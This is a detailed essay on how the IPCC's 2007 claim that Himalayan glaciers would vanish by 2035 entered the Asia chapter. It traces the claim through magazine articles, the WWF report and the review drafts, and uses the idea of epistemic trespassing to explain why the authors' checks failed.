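# The IPCC's Himalayan Glacier Error and How Claims Outside Authors' Competence Enter Assessment Reports

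## How the IPCC writes and checks its reports, and what judging outside one's field means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published research on climate change for governments. In 2007 it wrote that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Less than three years later, the IPCC (2010) withdrew the claim as poorly substantiated.

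The claim took up one paragraph of a 938-page volume. *The Himalayan glaciers* (2007), the section containing it, cites a single source for it, a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. The claim went through two rounds of review before publication. To see where a check could have stopped it, readers need to know who writes these volumes, who reads the drafts and who can overrule whom.

### Assessment reports and working groups

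In an assessment report, experts weigh the existing research on a subject and tell policymakers what it supports and how firmly. They do no new research for the report. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 to produce such reports on climate change. In 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC works. The council's review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), is also a good guide to who does what. Governments (194 in 2010) settle the scope, nominate authors and approve the summaries. More than a thousand volunteer scientists write and review the text.

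The IPCC divides its assessments among three working groups. Working Group I assesses the physical science of the climate, including ice. Working Group II assesses how climate change affects societies and ecosystems and how they might adapt, and Working Group III assesses ways of limiting emissions. Each group writes one volume, and a shorter Synthesis Report draws on all three. The 2007 report is officially called the Fourth Assessment Report because it was the fourth such set.

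The 2035 claim appeared in Chapter 10, on Asia, of Working Group II's volume. Glaciers themselves were Working Group I's subject, and in Chapter 4 of that group's volume the IPCC (2007) compared five estimates of the extent of the world's glaciers and ice caps. The newspaper The Independent later pointed out that Working Group I had the expertise on glaciers and that its volume did not mention 2035. The Asia chapter was meant to cover what shrinking glaciers would mean for the people living downstream, but its authors also put a date on the shrinking.

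### From outline to acceptance

The IPCC follows written procedures, which it adopted in 1999 and amended in 2003 and 2008. On authors and review, IPCC (2008) hardly differs from a January 2003 draft, the IPCC's *Procedures for Approving Methodology Reports* (2003), so the 2008 version is a fair guide to the rules that applied to the 2007 report.

A report begins with scoping, in which scientists and government representatives meet to sketch an outline. The Panel, made up of the member governments, then approves the outline. Authors therefore start from a list of subjects that others have set. The InterAcademy Council noted that governments are often interested in subjects with little peer-reviewed literature, such as the costs of adaptation.

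The next step is to choose authors. Renate Christ, then the IPCC's acting secretary, asked governments for names in the *Letter from IPCC to National governments inviting nominations of experts* (2003). Nominees needed "appropriate expertise", and each nomination had to specify a chapter and include a list of relevant publications. The IPCC's elected officers picked the teams from these names. Under the procedures, they had to aim for "a range of views, expertise and geographical representation", with at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. These aims apply to a team as a whole, and no rule required anyone to find a specialist for every subject in an outline.

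According to the IPCC (2007), every Working Group II chapter had at least two coordinating lead authors, who headed the team, along with six lead authors and two review editors. A team that knew too little about a subject could enlist contributing authors, who supplied text, graphs or data for the lead authors to incorporate. The volume had 183 contributing authors.

The team writes a first draft, and the heads of the working group send it out to experts, normally for eight weeks. The mailing list should include people with significant expertise in the areas the report covers. But the IPCC says reviewers comment "according to their own knowledge and experience", and its procedures don't require anyone to check that a specialist has read each passage. The authors then meet to answer the comments, usually with the review editors present, and write a second draft. This goes to the same experts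 and to governments, and each government returns one combined set of comments. The authors then revise the report again to produce the final draft.

The InterAcademy Council counted 22,205 expert comments on Working Group II's first drafts. The Asia chapter received 882 of them, fewer than any other regional chapter except the one on small islands. Its second draft drew 526 comments from experts and 145 from governments, so the chapter team had about 1,550 comments to answer in all. These totals don't show how many comments concerned glaciers or came from people who study them. The IPCC has to keep all written comments in an open archive for at least five years, which is why outsiders could later reconstruct the exchanges over the 2035 claim.

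Government delegates then meet to finalize the volume. They *approve* the Summary for Policymakers, a short digest of the main findings, by discussing and agreeing on every line. They only *accept* the underlying chapters, which means they consider the material comprehensive, objective and balanced, but it "has not been subject to line by line discussion and agreement". The cover of each volume must carry a notice to that effect. The 2035 claim appeared in the Asia chapter and, in part, in the Technical Summary, a longer digest of the chapters, so it was published through acceptance rather than line-by-line approval.

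### Who has the last word

Lead authors are responsible for their chapters. The working group must formally accept the text, but its delegates do not discuss the chapters line by line, so they will seldom change them. The InterAcademy Council said without qualification that the lead authors "have the final say on the content of their chapter".

Review editors are the closest thing the IPCC has to referees. Each chapter normally has two, one from the working group's elected leadership and the other an independent expert. They help find reviewers, advise the authors on contentious points, and must ensure that every substantive comment gets "appropriate consideration" and that the text reflects genuine controversies. If a significant scientific disagreement remains, they must ensure that an annex describes it. They take no part in the drafting, and the procedures give them no power to delete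 a sentence or withhold a chapter.

Review editors also report in writing when the work is done. For the 2007 report they signed a standard form, the IPCC's *Working Group II Fourth Assessment Statement by Review Editor* (2007), on which they had to explain any of its statements they could not affirm. The signature attests that the authors dealt with the comments, but it doesn't guarantee that the chapter is correct. Review editors could hardly guarantee that, since the IPCC expected them to have "a broad understanding of the wider scientific and technical issues", which falls well short of expertise in each.

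### The rule on grey literature

Grey literature is material from outside the peer-reviewed journals, such as reports by government agencies, companies and campaign groups. The IPCC allowed its authors to use it under certain conditions. An author had to assess the source critically, and the chapter team had to "review the quality and validity of each source" before using its results. If the source was unpublished, the author also had to send a copy to the heads of the working group, with contact details for one or two people who could say more about it. Reviewers could have a copy on request. The reference list had to include the source, followed by a statement that it was unpublished.

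The rule relied almost entirely on the chapter team's own assessment of a source. Reviewers saw the source only if they asked for it. Review editors had to ensure that authors selected and used such sources consistently across the report, but a poor source could pass that check. The rule did not exclude any type of source. It gave examples such as industry journals, working papers and workshop proceedings, and no clause ruled out magazines or campaign groups' reports. When the IPCC withdrew the 2035 claim, its leaders quoted the rule's words about quality and validity and regretted that the authors had applied the procedures poorly. The IPCC (2018) has since replaced the rule with a general procedure on the use of literature and added a protocol for handling possible errors.

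Working Group II would have struggled to write its volume under a ban on grey literature, although a ban would have been simpler. Much of what is known about how a given region or industry copes with drought or flooding never appears in a journal. The InterAcademy Council listed reports from farmer cooperatives, government agencies, the World Bank and UN bodies among the sources the group needs. It also cited Bjurström and Polk's count of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's previous report, published in 2001. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84 percent of the references in Working Group I's volume, 59 percent in Working Group II's and 36 percent in Working Group III's. An author who moved from the first group to the second would therefore have routinely encountered unrefereed sources.

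### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use standard terms to show how sure they are of their conclusions. For the 2007 report they had two numerical scales. The likelihood scale gives the probability that a well-defined event has happened or will happen. It runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1 percent) to "virtually certain" (above 99 percent), with "likely" meaning above 66 percent and "very likely" above 90 percent. The confidence scale rates how much the authors trust a statement, an analysis or a model. Its five steps run from "very low confidence" (less than 1 chance in 10 of being correct) through "medium" (about 5 in 10) to "very high" (at least 9 in 10).

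The InterAcademy Council illustrated the difference between likelihood and confidence with dice. A throw of two sixes is extremely unlikely, and we can say so with very high confidence. The Council's point was that the confidence rating then adds nothing to the likelihood rating. Working Group I relied mainly on likelihood and Working Group II mainly on confidence. Working Group III used neither and described in words how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed.

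Since IPCC authors do no research of their own for a report, these terms usually record their judgement of the literature. The guidance for the 2007 report asked them to give a traceable account of how they reached that judgement. It also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier versions for no good reason.

In the 2035 claim, the "likelihood" of the glaciers disappearing is "very high", which mixes the vocabulary of the two scales. The nearest term on either scale means odds of about 9 in 10 or better. The IPCC (2007) was more careful in the same chapter's executive summary, where it gave only medium confidence, about 5 in 10, to the statement that climate change had already affected many sectors in Asia.

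### Epistemic trespassing and deference

Everyone who writes an IPCC chapter is an expert in something, but a chapter covers more than any one person's expertise. The philosophy paper *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018, printed in *Mind* in 2019) applies the term to people who are competent to judge in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. Expertise here means having enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well, whatever titles a person holds. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill, or both in the second field.

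His opening example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and later the peace prize. Pauling then claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

Cases as plain as Pauling's are easy to spot. Ballantyne thinks the more common kind arises from what he calls hybridized questions, which people can answer only by combining evidence or methods from several fields. One example is what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, since palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each have part of the answer. A specialist in one of these fields who answers confidently without drawing on the others is trespassing, perhaps without noticing.

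When the Himalayan glaciers will disappear is a question of this type. Answering it requires measurements of the ice and its rate of loss, as well as projections of temperature and snowfall over the mountains. The Asia chapter as a whole drew on even more fields, since its authors also had to cover crop yields, permafrost, disease and ecosystems. Some trespassing seems almost unavoidable in a chapter with so broad a scope.

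Ballantyne argues that people who notice they are trespassing have reason to lower their confidence unless they can show that no harm was done. They might show that the other field has no evidence bearing on the question, or that their own evidence settles it. They might also argue that their skills carry over, which he expects to be among the most common defences, but he draws on psychology to doubt it. In one study he cites, professional historians and high school students tried to explain the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students, so the other historians' skills carried over only in part. Much of the other evidence comes from schoolchildren and laboratory puzzles, so it is only a rough guide to how senior scientists work, and other philosophers dispute how much trespassing is objectionable.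 Since most important questions cross boundaries, Ballantyne suggests that perhaps "we should never trespass alone". An IPCC team can follow that advice by working with contributing authors and expert reviewers.

In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning also use "trespassing" for lay people who reject what experts tell them. IPCC lead authors fall under the narrower sense, which covers experts who judge questions outside their own field.

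A person defers when they accept a claim because someone they judge to be an expert made it. Everyone does this constantly, and Ballantyne grants that a novice can responsibly believe expert testimony. Unlike a trespasser, who relies on their own judgement where it is not good enough, a person who defers relies on someone else's, and goes wrong when that someone is not an expert or never made the claim. Avoiding this also takes some skill, because it requires recognising an expert in an unfamiliar field, a problem that Ballantyne traces back to Plato.

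A lead author who knows little about ice and writes down a date for the end of the glaciers may have weighed the glacier evidence and misjudged it, or may have copied the date in the belief that glaciologists supported it. The text can look the same in both cases. But copying in good faith did not satisfy the grey literature rule, which required the team to judge the quality and validity of the source. If nobody on the team knew the field, they could do that properly only by finding someone who did.

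## 1991 to 2005: how the year 2035 was produced

The paragraph the IPCC withdrew contains two predictions with separate histories. The first is that the Himalayan glaciers will very probably disappear by 2035. The second, in the next sentence, is that the ice will lose four-fifths of its area by the same year, leaving 100,000 of an original 500,000 square kilometres. The area figures come from a Russian glaciologist's estimate for the world's glaciers outside the polar regions. Journalists got the prediction of disappearance from an Indian glaciologist in 1999, or believed they had. An Indian magazine printed both predictions together that April.

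### From Kotlyakov's paper to Down To Earth

Vladimir Kotlyakov of the Russian Academy of Sciences, a former president of the International Commission for Snow and Ice (ICSI), predicted that the "extrapolar glaciation of the Earth" would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 km² by 2350. His paper came out in 1996 in ICSI's *Variations of snow and ice in the past and at present*, a volume on the commission's research from 1987 to 1991. Banerjee and Collins (2010), who compared the documents in the chain for Yale Climate Connections, think he wrote it in 1991. Kargel, Armstrong and colleagues (2009), in *Complex and shifting Himalayan glacier changes point to complex and shifting climate*, describe the prediction as a rough estimate and add that it leaves out glaciers in basins of internal drainage, from which no river reaches the sea.

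Mridula Chettri quoted the prediction in *Glaciers beating retreat*, the cover story of the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth on 30 April 1999. Her version has "the glacier" instead of the Earth's extrapolar glaciation, and 2035 instead of 2350. Her story was about the Himalayas, so readers would naturally assume that the areas in the prediction were Himalayan too.

Just before this, Chettri quoted what she called a recent ICSI study of Asian glaciers. According to the quotation, Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others and were very likely to disappear by 2035 at the present rate. She then quoted Syed Iqbal Hasnain, a glaciologist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, who thought it might happen much sooner if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Hasnain chaired ICSI's working group on Himalayan glaciology and was the study's only credited author, so Chettri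 was citing the same man twice, although the quotations appear to show a commission and an independent expert in agreement.

Hasnain's report does not contain the quotation. Cogley and three co-authors found in a 2010 letter to Science, *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, that the report neither estimates when the glaciers will disappear nor compares their retreat with rates elsewhere. The magazine also came out more than two months before the working group was due to submit its final report, in July 1999, according to *Melting into thin air*, a companion piece to Chettri's in Down To Earth. Banerjee and Collins suspect that Chettri attributed to the report something she thought Hasnain had told her in an interview. She may instead have seen an earlier draft that contained a date, though Banerjee and Collins mention none.

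ICSI never published the report. The Austrian glaciologist Georg Kaser apparently scanned it and put it online in November 2009, at Cogley's request. For the ten years before that, people could cite the report as the source of the date but could not easily read it.

### From New Scientist to WWF

Fred Pearce, a British environment journalist, read Chettri's article and contacted Hasnain. According to Connor's *A distraction of Himalayan proportions* (2010), Pearce satisfied himself that the magazine had not misquoted Hasnain. Pearce's own article appeared in New Scientist on 5 June 1999. *After climategate glaciergate* (2010), a blog post, reproduces a part of it in which Pearce reports a forthcoming study that "predicts that most of the glaciers in the region will vanish within 40 years". He gave the year 2035 only for the central and eastern Himalayas, a narrower claim than Chettri's.

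The narrower claim was soon broadened. The Irish Times' *Melting glaciers threaten disaster in Nepal* reported on Pearce's article the next day. It mentions the central and eastern Himalayas in its second paragraph, but its opening line has most Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035. In March 2000, The Independent's *Meltdown in the mountains* treated the previously forthcoming study as finished. It described Hasnain presenting "the most detailed survey yet" to glaciologists in Birmingham the previous August, and gave the survey's conclusion in almost exactly the words Chettri had attributed to ICSI. The newspaper had good reason to call the finding largely unexpected. As it reminded readers, glaciologists writing for the IPCC five years earlier had expected the region's glaciers to last into the 22nd century even on pessimistic assumptions about warming.

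*The receding Gangotri* (2001), an article in the Indian magazine Frontline about the glacier that feeds the Ganges, repeated the sentence a year later, this time as a quotation from the working group's 1999 report. The scientists interviewed for the article were more careful. Deepak Srivastava, director of glaciology at the Geological Survey of India in Lucknow, thought the retreat significant but saw "nothing alarming about it". Hasnain himself complained that there was little data on how much ice the Himalayas gained and lost each year, and without such data it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted when the glaciers would disappear.

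The WWF report, *Overview of Glaciers*, followed in 2005. Thomas K and Chamling Rai compiled it from separate country reports on Nepal, India and China. Rajesh Kumar, who wrote the report on India, worked at Hasnain's university, although nothing shows that the 2035 sentence came from him. On page 25, the compilers attributed the sentence to the working group's 1999 report, as the climate website Skeptical Science points out. They also cited Pearce's New Scientist article. *The IPCC's 2035 prediction about Himalayan glaciers* (Cook, 2010) reproduces the passage, in which "likelihood" has become "livelihood".

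The WWF report probably didn't get the sentence from Pearce, who had written about the central and eastern Himalayas. Its introduction to the sentence gives the full names and abbreviations of the working group and the commission, and is very close to the one Frontline published in 2001. This suggests that the report copied from Frontline, or that both copied from another retelling. Either way, the report was at least two steps from anything Hasnain had written, and what he had written contained no date.

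### Which document the IPCC text came from

Because the Asia chapter cites the WWF report, Cogley traced the chapter's sentence about the glaciers disappearing by 2035 to WWF, then to New Scientist and finally to Hasnain's unpublished report. Banerjee and Collins argue instead that the text came directly from Down To Earth, and their evidence is better.

The 500,000 km² figure does not appear in the WWF report. In Down To Earth, as in the IPCC's paragraph, it comes shortly after the sentence about the glaciers disappearing. The IPCC's sentence containing the figure begins with "Its", although the previous sentence is about glaciers in the plural. "Its" referred to the Earth's extrapolar glaciation in Kotlyakov's paper and to "the glacier" in Chettri's article. Whoever prepared the IPCC text kept the pronoun but left out the words it referred to.

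The phrase "and perhaps sooner" has a similar explanation. In the IPCC paragraph it appears awkwardly between two conditions, that the present rate continues and that the Earth keeps warming at the current rate. Chettri had one condition in the quotation she attributed to ICSI and the other in Hasnain's remark that it might happen much sooner. Someone combined the two quotations and removed the attributions. Chettri and the IPCC also both wrote "the Himalaya", whereas Frontline and WWF wrote "the Himalayas".

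More of Down To Earth's wording appears elsewhere in the IPCC section. Both the magazine's cover story and the IPCC section introduce the glaciers as the source of "the innumerable rivers that flow across the Indo-Gangetic plains". The companion piece and the IPCC section both put the fresh water stored in Himalayan snowfields at about 12,000 cubic kilometres and describe the Gangotri glacier as "receding alarmingly in recent years". Down To Earth attributes both remarks to a named scientist, Bahadur, whom the IPCC section doesn't mention. The IPCC's figure for Gangotri's retreat between 1842 and 1935, 7.3 metres a year, is weaker evidence of borrowing from the companion piece, because it also appears in Frontline's 2001 article. The IPCC gives the glacier's length as 30.2 km, as Frontline does, while Down To Earth gives 25 km, so the IPCC evidently used at least one other source.

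The strongest evidence of copying is a mistake in arithmetic. Chettri's article came with a table of eight records of glacier retreat, and the IPCC printed the same records in the same order, adding a second entry for Gangotri. One row covers the Pindari glacier, whose snout, or lower end, retreated 2,840 metres in the 121 years from 1845 to 1966, an average of about 23 metres a year. Both tables gave 135 metres a year, which is the result if 2,840 is divided by 21. Connor, who credits the climatologist John Nielsen-Gammon with spotting the error, assumed that someone at the IPCC had made it. But the figure had already appeared in Down To Earth in 1999, and two people are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

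WWF's table has the right figure, 23 metres. It also differs from the IPCC's in most of its dates, in the spelling of glacier names and in listing a source for each entry. Banerjee and Collins considered whether WWF could have quietly corrected its report after the scandal broke, and checked a copy from 19 January 2010. The file still had its original creation date of March 2005, which makes a later correction less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nobody seems to know where Chettri got her table. Hasnain's report has a table with the same purpose, but it puts Pindari's retreat at 3,000 metres, and only one of Chettri's eight entries matches it.

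The IPCC has since corrected Pindari's rate of retreat from 135 to 23.5 metres a year. A reader could have spotted the mistake without knowing anything about glaciers, because the dates and the distance were in the same row and the next fastest glacier in the table retreated 36 metres a year. The Geological Survey of India measured a retreat of only 9.5 metres a year at Pindari between 1958 and 2001, according to Rediff's *Gangotri is shrinking 17 meters a year* (2007).

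### What Hasnain said, and whether 2350 became 2035

Hasnain and Pearce contradict each other about whether Hasnain gave the date. In *Debate heats up over IPCC melting glaciers claim* (2010), Pearce wrote that Hasnain had told him in an email interview that every glacier in the central and eastern Himalayas might be gone by 2035. By Pearce's account, Hasnain had never repeated the prediction in a peer-reviewed journal and now called the comment "speculative". But Hasnain told other reporters that he had never given a date. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035*, he had noticed the mistake ten years earlier and let it stand because it wasn't in a scientific journal. In Frontline's *Himalayan blunder* (2010), he said that he had only described the glaciers as receding rapidly, and that predicting a year would be speculation. He may have made much the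 same remark about speculation to both reporters, with Pearce taking it as an admission and Frontline as part of a denial.

Even the form of the interview is in doubt, since Inter Press Service and many other outlets reported that Pearce telephoned Hasnain. Banerjee and Collins point out that the emails would settle the matter if they survive. Some evidence supports Pearce's account. He contacted Hasnain specifically to check the claim, and Frontline found that Hasnain cited the New Scientist report in some of his later presentations, though without quoting himself. A writer defending Hasnain in Project Syndicate also accepts that he made the remark. But Chettri and Pearce aren't independent witnesses, because Pearce had read Chettri's article before he wrote his own.

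Dialogue Earth's *Himalayan glaciers "gone by 2035"* later quotes Hasnain, by then at The Energy and Resources Institute, again giving 2035 for the central and eastern Himalayas. But the quotation opens with the same sentence as the one in New Scientist, so a reporter may have reused it. Most likely, Hasnain said something in 1999 about the glaciers vanishing within a few decades, as a remark rather than a research result. Whether he gave the year himself remains unclear.

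The popular explanation for the year is that someone misread 2350 as 2035. This is almost certainly right for the sentence about glacier area, because the areas and much of the wording match Kotlyakov's and the two years contain the same four digits. Still, nobody has admitted to the slip, and the glaciologists who traced it were cautious. Cogley wrote that a bibliographic search "suggests" inaccurate copying, and Kargel and colleagues called it an apparent typographic error that they could trace only circumstantially.

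The explanation is much weaker for the disappearance sentence. Frontline stated it as fact in 2010, writing that Kotlyakov had expected the Himalayan glaciers to disappear by 2350. But he had written about glaciers worldwide and expected a fifth of their area to remain. Anyone who took the disappearance claim from his paper would have had to misread the place and the outcome as well as the year. The disappearance date could instead have caused the error in copying Kotlyakov's date. If Chettri already had 2035 in her notes from Hasnain, she could easily have written it again when copying Kotlyakov's 2350. This is also a guess, and the two dates may have matched by coincidence.

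### Checking the date with arithmetic

A careful reader could have rejected the paragraph without knowing any of this history. Cogley gives the area of the Himalayan glaciers as about 33,000 km². The paragraph's starting area is fifteen times that, and even the 100,000 km² it predicts for 2035 is three times the actual area. The opening sentence of the same section gives a nearly correct area of about three million hectares, or 30,000 km². The paragraph also contradicts itself by predicting both that the glaciers will disappear by 2035 and that 100,000 km² of them will remain that year.

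A second check uses the section's figures for Gangotri, which is 30.2 km long and was retreating by about 23 metres a year. At that rate, the snout would take about 1,300 years to reach the top of the glacier, and by 2035 it would have moved about 2 percent of the glacier's length. Even at the false Pindari rate of 135 metres a year, it would take more than 220 years to reach the top. This check is crude, because a glacier also thins along its whole length and can lose a lot of ice while its snout hardly moves. Kargel and colleagues warn that changes in length alone do not show whether a glacier is gaining or losing mass.

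Dividing the ice's thickness by its yearly thinning is a better test. Kargel and colleagues assume an average thickness of 125 metres for the Himalayas, based on radar soundings of two glaciers in Nepal and measurements on one in Tibet. They estimate 175 metres for the Khumbu glacier near Mount Everest. Glaciers in that area had been thinning by about 0.4 metres a year, and Kargel and colleagues use 0.5 metres for the whole range. Gangotri was thinning faster, losing nearly 1.2 metres of ice a year between 1999 and 2004, equivalent to 1.05 metres of water.

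| Ice | Thickness | Thinning per year | Time to melt away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himalayan average | 125 m | 0.5 m | 250 years |
| Khumbu, measured rate | 175 m | 0.4 m | about 440 years |
| Khumbu, if thinning speeds up | 175 m | 1 m | 175 years |
| Himalayan average at Gangotri's rate | 125 m | 1.2 m | a little over 100 years |

These are not forecasts, because thinning can speed up, particularly where lakes form on the ice. Kargel and colleagues thought Khumbu might shrink to a much smaller remnant by 2060 if that happened. Ice at the highest altitudes may survive any plausible warming. But for an average glacier to vanish between 2000 and 2035, it would have to thin by about 3.6 metres a year from the start, seven times the assumed rate.

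Glaciologists usually gave a larger multiple. Cogley calculated that the ice would have to melt 25 times as fast from 1999 to 2035 as it had from 1960 to 1999. Kaser, who had warned IPCC colleagues in 2006 about the date, put the factor at 20 in an interview for *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast* (Hood, 2010), and said temperatures would have to rise by at least 12 degrees Celsius.

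The gap between these factors and seven seems to come mainly from the thickness of the ice. The slides by Kargel and colleagues also include an estimate, with Cogley as the contact, that removing all the ice by 2035 would take a loss equal to 11 metres of water a year. Over 35 years that adds up to 385 metres, about three times the thickness they assume elsewhere in the slides. The IPCC section's figures imply similarly thick ice, since 12,000 km³ of water spread over 30,000 km² would be 400 metres deep. Specialists evidently had not settled how much ice the Himalayas held, but it could not all have disappeared by 2035 under any of these estimates.

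Later measurements support the same conclusion. *Himalayan glaciers melting at alarming rate, spy satellites show* (Leahy, 2019) reports that declassified spy satellite photographs showed the Himalayas had lost as much as a quarter of their ice in 40 years. At that pace, the rest would last more than another century.

Some of these numbers were not yet available when the IPCC's authors were writing. The thinning rate near Everest dates from 2008, and Kargel and colleagues put their slides together at the end of 2009. But the radar soundings were from 2000, and Cogley took both the area and the past rate of loss from a survey published in 2005. The IPCC's authors could also have checked the area without any outside source.

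## 2005 to 2007: how the Asia chapter adopted the claim and what reviewers said

The 2035 claim was already in the Asia chapter when the IPCC first sent it to reviewers. *Chapter 10* (Harasawa, Lal and colleagues, 2005), the draft open for comment until 4 November 2005, included the claim in section 10.6.2, one of two case studies near the end of the chapter, without naming a source. The IPCC later archived both review drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can trace the paragraph almost word by word to publication.

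### The authors

The first draft lists 18 authors: four coordinating lead authors, six lead authors and eight contributing authors. Murari Lal, a climate modeller from India and a coordinating lead author, later said that the team had no glaciologist. Rex Victor Cruz of the Philippines, another coordinating lead author, worked on forests and watersheds. Yasushi Honda studied the effects of heat on health, and Congxian Li and Yoshiki Saito specialised in river deltas.

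The two case studies suggest how much this mattered. The one on Asia's large river deltas, which Li and Saito knew well, cites about twenty works in the second draft. The one on glaciers cites a single work, a 2002 publication by Hasnain, for the recent retreat of the Gangotri glacier. The same team wrote both for the same reviewers. There may have been more recent research on deltas, but a glaciologist would hardly have written a section on the Himalayas with only one reference.

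The people running Working Group II worried that the team had too few contributing authors and drew on too few countries. In the IPCC's *Expert Review of First Order Draft* (2005), Jean Palutikof passed on the views of the group's co-chairs and its technical support unit, the small staff that managed the drafts and the review. She told the authors that eight contributing authors was a low number for such a large continent. Six of the 18 authors came from China and five from Japan, but only Lal came from India and nobody from Indonesia. "It will look better in the final chapter", she wrote, if more countries took part, but she did not ask which subjects the team lacked the expertise to cover.

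The second draft listed the same 18 names. The authors recruited more contributors before publication, but only one contributing author came from outside the region. That ruled out most of the world's glaciologists, although India and China had their own.

Palutikof also told the authors that they had a rather small literature to assess and that their statements were too general. She recommended several papers, including one in Nature with projections for 2030, and offered to send copies of others. She wrote that they would arrive at "the quantitative statements that policymakers are looking for" only with such papers. The support unit had already complained that readers of an earlier, internal draft often couldn't tell whether the authors meant the 2030s, the 2050s or the 2080s. The glacier paragraph gave a date, a starting area and a final area. It was the kind of statement the unit wanted,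 which may help explain why it soon appeared in the draft summary too.

### The first round: six comments and none about 2035

The InterAcademy Council's account of the comments on the first draft differs from Banerjee and Collins's. The comment file contains 882 numbered entries from experts. Six concern the glacier section, and none of them questions the date.

Shavkat Azimov of the Tajik Academy of Sciences shared the authors' concern about the glaciers and sent figures showing that Tajikistan's were shrinking too. Thinley Namgyel of Bhutan's National Environment Commission recommended an online report on glaciers in Nepal and Bhutan by the UN Environment Programme and ICIMOD, a mountain research centre in Kathmandu. The authors answered "Yes – revised", but the revised section mentions Nepal and Bhutan only in a list of countries whose people depend on the rivers.

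Uriel Safriel of the Hebrew University asked how much of the section related to the last five years. The authors replied that they had provided the available statistics on recent trends, but only one of the nine records in their table of retreating glaciers extended past 1995. If they had tried to date the rest of their material, they would have had to look up where it came from.

Suam Kim, of Pukyong National University in South Korea, proposed deleting the table, which contained the false rate of retreat for the Pindari glacier. He gave no reason, and the authors dismissed the proposal as an "irrelevant editorial comment".

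The sixth comment, from the energy and environment consultant Toufiq Siddiqi, made the section worse. The first draft ended by asking whether the Ganges, the Indus and the other rivers of northern India would become seasonal "in the near future", and Siddiqi wrote that the authors should try to give at least a partial answer. In the second draft of *Chapter 10*, Harasawa, Lal and colleagues (2006) replaced the question with an uncited forecast that current trends "heavily suggest" the rivers will become seasonal.

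The authors introduced another mistake in the same revision. The first draft put the population of the Ganges basin at 500 million, about 10 percent of humanity, which is a little high but roughly right. The second draft changed this to 10 percent of the population "in the region". When a reviewer asked which region, the authors answered South Asia. By the chapter's own population figures, 500 million people would be more than a third of South Asia's population. The phrase still appeared in the published chapter, and the IPCC later deleted it in a list of errata.

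The paragraph with the 2035 claim went into the second draft unchanged except for the number of the table it referred to.

Some comments on the chapter as a whole came closer to the problem than any of the six. Michael Brady of the Canadian Forest Service complained that some of the references seemed to be grey literature and that others were secondary sources that probably didn't contain the original finding. The authors replied that they would avoid grey literature from before 1995 and give the support unit copies of what they did cite. The cut-off didn't address quality, and a campaign group's report from 2005 would pass it. Louis Lebel of Chiang Mai University found no critical assessment of the evidence. He wrote that in a few places the authors seemed to be telling an "impacts story" whatever the evidence to the contrary. They replied, "Noted with regrets."

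Govindarajan Srinivasan of the India Meteorological Department suggested removing the case studies. He had already called the chapter lengthy, so he probably wanted to shorten it, but the cut would also have removed the 2035 claim. The authors refused because they considered case studies important "to demonstrate the impacts of climate change".

### The second round: Saltz, Fowler and Japan

Comments on the second draft were due by 21 July 2006. Experts sent 526 on the Asia chapter and governments sent 145. The IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006) contains the experts' comments and begins with the support unit's assessment. The unit called the chapter "very hard-going" and 25 percent too long. It also said the authors had not paid proper attention to earlier comments, so the chapter had not advanced enough. The authors wrote next to this, "Hopefully addressed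 this time".

Five people wrote the twelve expert comments on the glacier section. One was Clair Hanson of the support unit, and none of the other four gave an affiliation with a glaciological institute. Only two comments dealt with the prediction itself, both by David Saltz of the desert research institute at Ben Gurion University in Israel.

Saltz asked what "Its" referred to in the sentence about the shrinking area. The authors answered "Glaciers" and left the word in. His next comment was on the area the ice would supposedly shrink to: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one."

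This was the best chance anyone had to stop the claim in review. Saltz didn't need to know anything about ice to see the contradiction. To resolve it, the authors would have had to check their sources to work out which prediction was right. They would then have found that the two statements had different origins and that one was about glaciers worldwide. Their reply reads as if they noticed the comment only while filling in the form, after they had revised the text.

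Anyone working quickly down the list could easily have mistaken this comment for another of Saltz's dozens of corrections to grammar and punctuation. In the file, it stands between the question about "Its" and a request to remove the word "the". The support unit had asked the authors to discuss substantive comments as a team and to deal with the rest in a few words.

He also asked the authors to delete the sentence after the 2035 date, which said the glaciers would decay at "rapid, catastrophic rates". They did, which removed the most alarming wording in the paragraph but left the numbers unchanged.

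A third objection concerned the draft's claim that the Gangotri glacier's rate of retreat was increasing "more than two-and-a-half fold per year". Saltz pointed out that this did not agree with the figures that followed. The rate had risen about two and a half times between two long periods, from 7.3 metres a year before 1935 to 18 metres a year afterwards. The authors answered that it was "actually hard to tell" because the values were averages. They seem not to have understood that the words "per year" were the mistake.

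Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University had published on the climate of the Karakoram, the range at the western end of the Himalayas, and knew more about the subject than the other reviewers. She questioned the sentence that blamed the glaciers' retreat mainly on global warming. She doubted that it was true of the very large Karakoram glaciers, since measurements in a 2005 paper by Hewitt suggested that these were expanding. Local trends in rain, snow and temperature would explain the expansion. She also told the authors to cite a 2005 Nature paper by Barnett and colleagues.

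The authors wrote that they could not obtain the references and would consider them for the final version. Access may have been a real difficulty for some of them, and they gave another reviewer the same answer about a paper on crops. But the support unit had offered in the first round to send them papers, and Nature is widely available. The published paragraph makes no exception for the Karakoram. Fowler had not mentioned 2035, so the authors could have accepted everything she wrote and kept the date. But they would have had to read a specialist's paper on the region's glaciers, which might have made them doubt the date.

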